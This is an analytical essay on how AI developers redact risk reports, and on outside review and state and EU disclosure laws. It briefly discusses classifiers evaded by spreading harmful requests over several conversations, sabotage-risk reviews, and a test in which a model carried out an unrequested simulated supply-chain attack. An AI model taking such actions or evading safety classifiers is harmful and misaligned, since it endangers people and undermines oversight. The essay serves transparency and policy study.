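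Anthropic's case studies, including those of real attempts at a biological weapon, describe operations that the company has already stopped, so their danger to it has mostly passed. The passages redacted from its risk report, including a paragraph about a bug bounty, describe defences that are still in use. For example, in February Anthropic removed part of its description of how its threat intelligence team looks for misuse, but in September it published what the team had found.

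A reader of the case studies can learn which behaviour led the company to notice someone, and avoid it. Reading that others have tried to use an AI model for a biological weapon may also give someone the idea. But banks, police forces and rival developers can watch for the same methods, and Anthropic reports that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. There are many such defenders and no private channel reaches them all, which in Swire's terms favours publication.

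The case studies also fill part of the gap left by the scope of the risk reports, because they cover cyberattacks and fraud, which have no chapter in a risk report. Readers still cannot tell how common misuse is. The case studies can include only misuse that Anthropic detected, so twenty published cases could be nearly all of the total or a small fraction of it.

The two series would be more useful if readers could connect them. In February, Anthropic kept its weaker models, such as Haiku 4.5, under lighter protections because it judged that they would add little to the risk of a catastrophe even if an attacker had full access to them. The September cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, with one exception, no Fable or Mythos models. It would help readers test the February judgement if they knew which models the people in the biological cases used and how far those people got.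 Anthropic could publish this information without printing any of the requests.

### Other developers

Counting redactions works only for a company that marks them. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that xAI published no biological results. A developer that publishes none has nothing to redact, so it could truthfully claim that its system card contains no redactions.

The same caution applies to safeguards. Anthropic's twelve notices don't necessarily make it more secretive than a rival whose document has none, because the rival may have written only a paragraph about its safeguards. Rivals also haven't reported gaps like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, and outsiders can't tell whether those companies had no such failures, didn't look for them, or found some and didn't disclose them.

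A fair comparison would use a fixed list of questions, as the STREAM standard does for tests. Each developer would answer every question, summarise the answer or state that it had been removed. For misuse, the list might cover the uplift figure, the number of users exempt from the classifiers, the classifiers' failure rate, the average time to repair a jailbreak and the hazards that nobody assessed. Anthropic's February report gives an uplift figure for an older model and the number of exempt users in round numbers. It gives no figure for the failure rate or repair time, and partly covers the unassessed hazards in a footnote and an appendix.

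## Confidential review in place of publication

A developer that removes a passage from its public risk assessment can still show the passage to an outside reviewer. If the reviewer publishes an opinion on it, the public gets a second judgement of the risk and attackers learn very little.

### How a review works

The best-documented reviews are those METR has done for Anthropic. They concern misaligned models, not misuse, but a reviewer could handle a misuse analysis in much the same way. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the steps METR took to review a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

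On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full report, with its proposed redactions. The team discussed the report with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Some answers led the team to drop objections or treat them as less serious. The team sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR reviewed the new version and withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. On 4 March METR gave Anthropic both reviews to check for sensitive information. METR published both, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

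In the invented hospital example, the company removed the sentence saying that its classifier stopped only 35 of 100 requests spread over several conversations. A reviewer would read that sentence, ask how the testers had divided the requests and whether engineers had repaired the weakness, and consider whether the rating still made sense. The published opinion might be:

> We read the removed passage. It describes a weakness that the company had not fixed when it released the model, and an attacker could use the description. We agree with the decision to remove it, but we would rate the risk as high rather than moderate.

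Readers learn from this that the weakness is serious enough to change an expert's rating, which they couldn't learn from the redaction notice. But they don't have the figure of 35, so they can't tell whether the reviewer is being too strict. They have to trust that the reviewer is competent and honest, and that the company showed the reviewer everything relevant. The reviewer usually has to trust the company about that too.

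### METR's findings on redactions

Anthropic first asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions in 2025, for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), there were four things to assess:

1. what kind of text Anthropic had removed, and how much
2. whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
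3. whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
4. whether any removed text mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report

The last of these is especially useful because readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing text would change an expert's mind.

The removed text covered Anthropic's filtering of training data, its training methods, the differences between its models and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed text and found the redactions justified on balance. Because METR had both versions, it could also confirm that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred,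 which someone with only the public version can't do.

METR asked for one change. Anthropic had removed from the public version its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR wanted a summary of that evidence included. Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The estimate stayed secret, which METR thought was appropriate, but readers now knew that a reviewer had seen the evidence and relied on it.

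The March 2026 review involved five redactions from the report on Opus 4.6, each marked with a footnote. That report is separate from the broader risk report Anthropic issued the same month. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. METR also said that one of the passages labelled intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that it would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security" for the passage labelled public safety.

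METR made no such finding in May 2026, when it reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions. The section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of this evidence. In March, METR had also not judged whether the report should include information from its private correspondence with Anthropic. So a reviewer can approve every redaction in a report without considering evidence that the drafters never included. Anthropic's redaction rule doesn't cover such evidence either.

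METR also did not review the two weapons chapters of the February risk report, so it has no published view on the twelve marked removals there. Its earlier findings are a poor guide to these removals because most of the passages it read contained commercial information, and it had to decide whether the public's interest outweighed the company's. Nearly all the removals in the weapons chapters concern safeguards, so a reviewer would mainly have to judge what an attacker could do with the text.

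### Outside review of misuse

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, has piloted a review of the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report. The pilot is the closest precedent for confidential review of a misuse analysis, and a model for an arrangement in which an assessor sees all the non-public data behind the developer's rating, gets answers to follow-up questions and then publishes a conclusion about the risk.

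A reviewer's access to the data matters because even the full text of Anthropic's February report might not have included the benchmark scores missing from the public version.

SecureBio sets out its terms for testing models before release in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and if its access was too limited for a proper assessment, it tells the public. Developers read its report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

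SecureBio decides for itself which biological details are too dangerous to publish. It checks them against a set of questions that models ought to refuse, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. This separates security concerns from commercial ones, which a developer can easily mix. The developer may argue for protecting its trade secrets, but SecureBio, which has less to lose from an embarrassing result, makes the decision about security.

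Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's defences against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The redacted version, published in May 2025, lists three kinds of content that the internal version covers in more detail: proprietary information, information that could enable attackers, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining. Only the second is a security reason for leaving text out. An outsider who had read both versions could have told the public how much of the missing text fell into each category.

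SecureBio is not entirely independent of the assessments it might review. According to *SecureBio*, an unofficial online summary of the organization's work with Anthropic, it helped develop several of the biological tests used on Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who helped write a test will understand its results unusually well, but may be slow to notice if it measures the wrong thing. A second reviewer who did not help design the tests would reduce this problem.

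A biologist may also be the wrong person to judge some of the removed text. He could say whether the name of a virus would help an attacker, but he might not know whether a paragraph about vetting would help an impostor or one about access keys would help a thief. A review of the February weapons chapters would also have needed someone who understood computer security and fraud.

Outside experts sometimes carry out a less thorough review. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's September 2026 report on real cases of misuse before its release. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him telling reporters that the report contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Readers can learn from his reaction that an expert took the cases seriously, but not whether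 the company left out worse ones. He could have judged that only if he had seen the cases it chose not to include.

### Checks inside the company

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full text of each risk report, and they are in a better position to notice omissions of that kind. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic made all the redacted text available to its technical employees. It also asked its internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

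An engineer who runs the classifiers may know that a reassuring sentence about them is wrong, while an outside reviewer might never think to question it. Anthropic (2026) announced in March that it had expanded the ways staff can report violations of its scaling policy and had given them an informal way to ask whether something might be one. But the public rarely hears about such questions. If no employee complains, the report may be fair, or employees may not want to damage a company whose shares they own. In 2025, METR tried to connect the internal and external checks by asking Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the pilot report or the documents it relied on.

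Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the company's directors, has a more formal role. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewer. The trust did not request a review of the August report. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would request one next time at the latest. August would have been a good occasion, since Anthropic was correcting its February rating after finding the gap in its classifiers.

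For the August report, the company also tried using a model as a reviewer. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the model's review described the section it examined as candid and largely faithful, but one part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports".

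The review also criticised Anthropic for redacting one incident in full. It concerned the model's alignment, not misuse, and the review rated it among the most informative incidents on that subject. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, according to The Next Web, but the incident stayed out of the report.

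The American mapping guidelines give the same advice. Without the review, readers would also not have known that an incident of this importance existed. But they can't judge its importance for themselves, and the only published opinion on it comes from a model made by the company that withheld the incident.

A model can search far more internal material than an outside team could read in a month, so it may be good at finding a passage that contradicts the company's own records. But the developer trains the model, writes its instructions and decides which files it can open. The review began by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. That conflict of interest is less direct when the subject is human misuse, but the developer has the same control. An outside reviewer could reduce the problem by writing the instructions, choosing the files and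 checking a sample of the answers.

### Government testers

Government testers can see some material that private reviewers can't, because their staff may hold security clearances. Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) both test models, sometimes before release, and companies can use the results in their own assessments.

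The institutes tend to publish results rather than methods. The American institute's result for o1-preview, for example, let outsiders check one of Righetti's criticisms. In September 2026 the British institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, so this was a test of the model's own behaviour, but a person could misuse the same ability. The published figures came without instructions for repeating the attack.

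Such results don't tell readers whether a developer's redactions are justified. A government tester would have to compare the full misuse analysis with the public one and publish an opinion on the difference. It could do so without revealing anything classified, for instance by stating that it had read every removed passage and that none contradicted the published rating. But a government may have its own reasons to stay silent, such as protecting its relations with a company that voluntarily lets it test models, or keeping a weakness secret because its own agencies could use it.

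### Who controls the review

All of these arrangements except government testing depend heavily on the developer, which usually chooses the reviewer and may avoid likely critics. A reviewer who hopes for another invitation may also soften criticism. The Trust's power to approve reviewers partly addresses these problems, provided the trustees look for critics and don't simply accept the company's list. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results and discloses whether a developer paid for the work, but neither rule removes a reviewer's wish to be invited back.

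There is some evidence that a reviewer can be critical anyway. METR (2026) wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original February report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this.

METR works under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's reviews or veto their publication altogether. In March, Anthropic's check for sensitive information led to only one change, when METR reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. The check in May led to no changes. METR could have told readers about any redactions, and it wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

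The veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know about it while they write. If the company uses it to block critical reviews, the published ones will mislead the public. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, seven favourable and three critical, and blocks two of the critical ones. Then 88% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 70% of all ten. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. Readers who know that a review is under way will notice if it never appears.

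Reviewers also see only part of the evidence. Anthropic questioned five employees again after their answers to the staff survey implied more risk, and METR received only summaries of those exchanges. METR said so in its review, and a reviewer can do little else when a company won't or can't provide more. Relying on summaries would be a bigger problem for a misuse analysis. To judge whether a classifier works, a reviewer needs to see the requests that got through, and a company may consider those the most dangerous text it has.

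Another difficulty is that review takes time. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, the day before METR's official review began, so readers had the company's account for weeks before they had METR's. The review of the automated research section took longer, from 6 March to 27 April. By then METR could take into account that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the harm in question. A lack of reports would be less reassuring to a reviewer of misuse, because people who use a model to plan an attack try to hide it.

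Reviewing every model before release would be slow, but several models often share the same safeguards, so a reviewer could examine those between releases. Only new test results and changes to the safeguards would then need urgent review. A company could also publish its reviewer's opinion of the redactions first, because comparing two versions of a text takes less time than checking all the evidence behind it.

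More ambitious proposals would give outsiders continuing access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews were limited in time and relied on what Anthropic provided, so by this standard they offer fairly modest assurance. Stating the level of each review would help keep readers from assuming that all independent reviews are equally reliable.

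In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. In early October, less than four weeks later, no reviews had yet been published. How useful the pledges are against misuse will depend on whether evaluators can examine a company's systems as well as its reports, and whether they can publish criticism without its permission. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems could have compared every platform where people used Claude with those where the biological classifiers were running, which might have exposed the gap on the contractors' platforms.

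## What AI laws require developers to publish and allow them to redact

A company can't drop a legal requirement whenever it likes, as it can its own redaction rule or its practice of inviting reviewers. Since January 2026, California has regulated what the largest developers publish about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

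### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing its general method for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

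The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", or escaping the control of its developer or user.

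Biological misuse clearly fits this definition, but much computer misuse doesn't, because someone who directs a break-in and uses a model as an assistant is supplying the human oversight. The invented hospital trial, in which novices broke into a network with a model's help, would probably fall outside the law for that reason. The $50 million of damage assumed for such an attack is also far below the threshold.

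The redaction clause lets a developer redact information from the documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

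The notice in the invented classifier example would probably satisfy this clause, because it gave both the character of the removed text and the reason for removing it: the passage described a weakness that an attacker could exploit. "Passage removed: sensitive" probably would not, unless the company could show that saying more would reveal the secret. A company may not redact text merely because it is embarrassing. The word "necessary" could also limit redactions. If a company could protect the public by withholding the method of attack and still publish the failure rate, removing both seems unnecessary.

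Like Anthropic's voluntary rule, the clause doesn't cover an awkward figure that a drafter leaves out of a summary from the start. But SB 53 also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the invented classifier guarded against biological weapons. A company might well break this rule if it wrote that the classifier stopped 96 of 100 harmful requests, while knowing that the classifier stopped only 35 when testers spread them over several conversations. It probably wouldn't break the rule if it wrote only that the classifier "blocks most harmful requests, though it is less reliable against some methods". The ban may therefore do more than the redaction clause to prevent undisclosed omissions.

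The clause doesn't require developers to send the state a copy of the full text, so only the developer is sure to have it. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would presumably have to sue and ask for the text in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The attorney general is most likely to hear about an improper redaction from an employee. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and these employees would often know whether a removed paragraph described a jailbreak or just a bad result.

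The California law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. For example, if a company tests its model for nuclear weapons risks under a federal contract that forbids it to publish the results, it may not have to publish a summary of them.

### How the California bill changed

In the summer of 2025, the bill required much more disclosure than the final law does. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that would have required developers to publish every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers would have set the schedule themselves and could have made redactions on the same grounds as in the final law.

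By the next hearing, on 11 September, the bill had made those assessments confidential. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". A large developer now sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request, and within the agency only staff who need the information may see them. The legislature's stated reason was that the assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety.

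The state doesn't receive the full assessments either. The five-year retention rule covers redactions in documents that a developer publishes, so it no longer seems to apply to internal-use assessments, which it explicitly covered in July.

It is reasonable to keep some of this material private for security, because an internal model may be more capable than any public one and have weaker safeguards, so a description of its weaknesses could help a thief or a dishonest contractor. But that doesn't justify withholding everything from the public, even an overall rating. The committee itself wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

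The rules for released models also became looser. The July bill would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, rather than summaries, along with the results of assessments by outside firms they had hired. They would also have had to disclose how much access those firms had before release, and any limits on what the firms could tell the public or the government. If releasing a model posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead. Almost none of this information would have helped an attacker. Readers of METR's reviews can learn about Anthropic's veto because METR chose to mention it, but the July bill would have required Anthropic to disclose such a limit itself.

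The July version also counted the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as dangerous. Changing this to attacks without human oversight removed from the bill much of ordinary computer misuse, in which a model assists a human hacker.

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the legislature also dropped an audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2030, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a fair summary of the outcome.

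### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its law in 2025 and then replaced the text with a version much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the amending bill, a large developer will have to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It may redact sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full records for five years.

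Two law firms report different maximum penalties for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three state laws, gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation.

New York's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of serious incidents. It may pass them to other government bodies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also has a section on rulemaking, which might let the state decide what a summary must contain or how specific an explanation must be.

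### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's redaction clause almost word for word. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. The bill's main addition is an annual audit requirement for large developers, starting in January 2028.

The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted version of everything the developer published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and can forbid copying or note-taking.

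The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. It describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, and explains what information the auditor reviewed and how. Within 30 days, the developer must post a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

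The Illinois audit requirement improves on METR's reviews for Anthropic, which were voluntary and which the company could have vetoed. An Illinois developer has to publish the audit even if it is unfavourable. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section, including the redaction clause, so it can compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a system card and judge whether each removal was necessary. The act doesn't specifically require a list of redactions or an opinion on each one, so an auditor might cover them in a sentence.

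When the attorney general asks for access to the audit report, the developer gives him a redacted copy, which could hide evidence of improper redactions. Suppose an auditor writes that a company removed a classifier's failure rate to avoid criticism, and quotes the rate. The company could redact that passage on security grounds, and the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, would see only the redaction. The auditor would know that the redaction was improper, but it may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and the provisions on audits don't say whether it could warn him. California's abandoned version would have avoided part of this problem, because the auditor would have written the summary and sent it directly to the attorney general.

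An Illinois audit also checks whether a company followed the rules and its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether "low" was the right rating for biological risk. Because audits are annual, one could come many months after customers have chosen a model.

Finding auditors may be difficult at first. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify, because ordinary auditing firms may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

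### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model and assess and reduce its risks.

Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to keep confidential what they learn from companies, including trade secrets and information that bears on public or national security. It doesn't specify what a developer should put in a system card.

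A developer that signs the code of practice's Safety & Security Chapter agrees to assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other risks, and to give the AI Office a full model report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact that report only where national security law requires it.

The public may get much less, because a signatory publishes a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary should describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the signatory can remove whatever would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the chapter does not require an explanation for each removal.

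Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table sets out the rules for a large developer that releases a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
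| Published at release | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments and results, in machine-readable form | A summary, where necessary |
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law | Sensitive details | Same as California | Protecting safeguards and commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | Required, as far as security permits | Required | Required, as far as security permits | No separate duty |
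| Who sees the full text | Developer | Developer | Developer; auditor from 2028 | Developer and AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations on one reading | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

### A developer that publishes nothing about biology

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue tests a new model and finds that it gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon. The company wants to release the model with a system card that doesn't mention biology.

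In California, a developer whose framework provides for biological tests couldn't silently leave them out of its public reporting. It has to summarise the assessment and its result in the system card or another published report. Omitting both would be a failure to publish a compliant document.

The company could try to redact the whole summary on grounds of public safety. It would still have to describe what it had removed and why, so readers would learn that a biological assessment existed. It would also have trouble showing that removing everything was necessary, because an overall rating would help an attacker very little.

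SB 53 is less clear about how short a summary can be, since it doesn't define the word or require any numbers. A company might comply by writing "We assessed the risk from biological weapons and judged it acceptable with our safeguards", if it honestly and reasonably believed that. So the law probably requires a company to say something about biological risk, but it may allow a single sentence that readers can't check.

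The result should be much the same under New York's amended law from January 2027. In Illinois, the duty to publish a release report has no delayed start, but the report must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, and the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. A company could argue that it has nothing to summarise in 2027, but it would gain little because California would still require the summary. From 2028, an auditor could read the full biological analysis and compare it with the one sentence in the system card.

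In the EU, a signatory would have to give the AI Office the complete analysis. The signatory might then publish nothing about biology, arguing that a public summary wasn't necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could disagree, and would have good reason to with such a serious finding. The EU rules may require the least publication of the four sets of rules, even though they require the most disclosure to regulators.

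If the company had signed the European code but never tested for biological weapons, it would be in breach, because the code requires every signatory to assess biological risk. Whether it would also violate California's law is uncertain. The law requires a framework that describes how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk includes biological weapons. But the committee described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks, which suggests that a company could openly state that it doesn't. If the framework promises biological tests and the company skips them, breaking that promise is a separate violation. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to describe its tests vaguely.

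In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, but the report does not have to cover catastrophic risk. Such a developer could release a model as dangerous as a larger developer's and lawfully leave out biological risk without saying so.

### Objections to the exceptions

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wanted broader protection for companies. In a joint letter that the committee reprinted, they argued that making developers justify redactions is less effective than exempting trade secrets, cybersecurity information and other confidential material from disclosure. They also said that quarterly reporting to the state was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries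 might obtain the reports.

The fear of a leak is reasonable, because an agency that collects summaries from every large developer is a more tempting target than any one company's system card. Redaction notices also carry some risk, but SB 53 already lets a company shorten its explanation when the details are dangerous. If companies had no duty to explain redactions, readers couldn't tell whether the missing text described a jailbreak or was just embarrassing to the company.

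To support their case, the trade groups quoted the expert working group that Governor Newsom convened on AI policy. The working group had advised that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, and should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them. That advice is good, but it does not count against a law that requires public summaries and permits redactions.

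Anthropic supported the bill partly because, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to disclose less in order to compete if the law didn't require disclosure. A company that publishes an embarrassing uplift figure has less to lose if its rivals must publish something comparable, but a duty to publish summaries doesn't guarantee that those summaries will be comparable.

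The opposite complaint is that the exceptions are too wide. The working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Like those companies, developers know more about the dangers of their products than anyone else. A developer in California decides what is necessary to redact, writes the explanation for the redactions, and keeps the only unredacted copy that the law requires. It can also redact information to protect trade secrets, a reason unrelated to attackers. A company might claim that its classifier's failure rate is commercially valuable because a competitor could use it in advertising.

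SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 for other reasons, would have addressed part of this problem by letting the attorney general request unredacted copies of the records companies made under it. Adding that power to SB 53 would create little work for companies, since they already have to keep the removed text for five years. It would create some risk of a leak, but the attorney general would need to request only passages he had reason to doubt.

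The trade groups mostly object to what companies have to disclose and explain. The more serious defect is that no official can check a redaction without going to court. A legislature could address both by letting companies write short public notices about dangerous passages and giving a small number of officials access to the redacted text. The trade groups would probably still object to that access.

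### How the rules are working so far

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force by October 2026. Anthropic published its February risk report less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The report marks twelve removals but gives no reason for two of them, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to describe the character and justification of each redaction.

The duty to explain redactions may not apply to Anthropic's risk reports, however. SB 53's redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, such as its framework and release reports. Anthropic issues its risk reports under its own scaling policy, which is separate from its compliance framework. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to mark and explain redactions, the attorney general could penalise it for breaking the promise. The same promise in a voluntary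 policy is harder to enforce, although a misleading statement in either document could be a violation.

The states will also publish reports, but readers won't learn much about redactions from them. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to issue a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general has to issue one on employees' disclosures. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and neither has to include a count of redactions or an assessment of the reasons for them. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

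Anyone who wants to know how often companies cite public safety as a reason for redacting will therefore have to count the cases in the system cards. The redacted Illinois audits can't appear before 2028. They may be the first documents required by an American state for which someone outside the company has compared the public text with the unredacted original.

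## Sabotage and terrorism in US nuclear licensing

No US state requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. To run a nuclear reactor, however, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which first studies what could go wrong. For decades, the NRC and its predecessor left deliberate attacks out of most of the public part of these studies. Several courts have examined their reasons, some of which concerned security, as an AI developer's might.

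### Two reviews and a hearing

The NRC conducts two reviews of each application. The safety review, under the Atomic Energy Act, covers whether the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The environmental review, under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), covers how the project will affect its surroundings. NEPA requires an agency to consider significant effects before it decides and to tell the public that it has done so, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects.

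For a smaller project, staff may begin with a short environmental assessment. If they find no significant effect, they publish that finding and stop. Otherwise they must write a full environmental impact statement.

People with an interest in the outcome can request a hearing, as the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) explains. They submit specific objections, called contentions, with supporting facts or expert opinion, and a three-member board decides which to hear. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners who head the agency and then to a federal court. But nobody can challenge an NRC rule in a licensing hearing, so a rule that excludes a subject normally keeps it out of the hearing.

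### Enemies of the United States

In 1967, the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974, adopted 10 CFR 50.13. Under this rule, an applicant doesn't have to design a plant to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

The rule grew out of a dispute over two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, where an objector named Siegel wanted the builders to plan for an attack from Cuba. The Commission answered that no one could practicably design a civilian plant to resist modern weapons, and that defending the country was the government's job. It thought the chance of an attack on any particular plant was extremely speculative. It also said an inquiry would involve very sensitive information about defence and diplomacy. In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld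 the rule.

From the start, therefore, secrecy was one reason for leaving attacks out, though the Commission could have defended the rule without it. The rule doesn't cover attackers who are not enemies of the United States, such as a disgruntled employee, so a plant still has to guard against them.

### Sabotage and the risk estimates

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how often reactors would have serious accidents and how many people would die. Its analysts worked out chains of failures and combined the probabilities of the failures in each chain. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup pump independently fails once in 100 attempts, both fail together about once in 100,000 years. This calculation doesn't work for sabotage, because a saboteur can break the pipe and disable the pump on the same night. The study left sabotage out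 of its estimates because its analysts had no way to calculate the probability, although they didn't expect the consequences to be worse than those of the most severe accidents.

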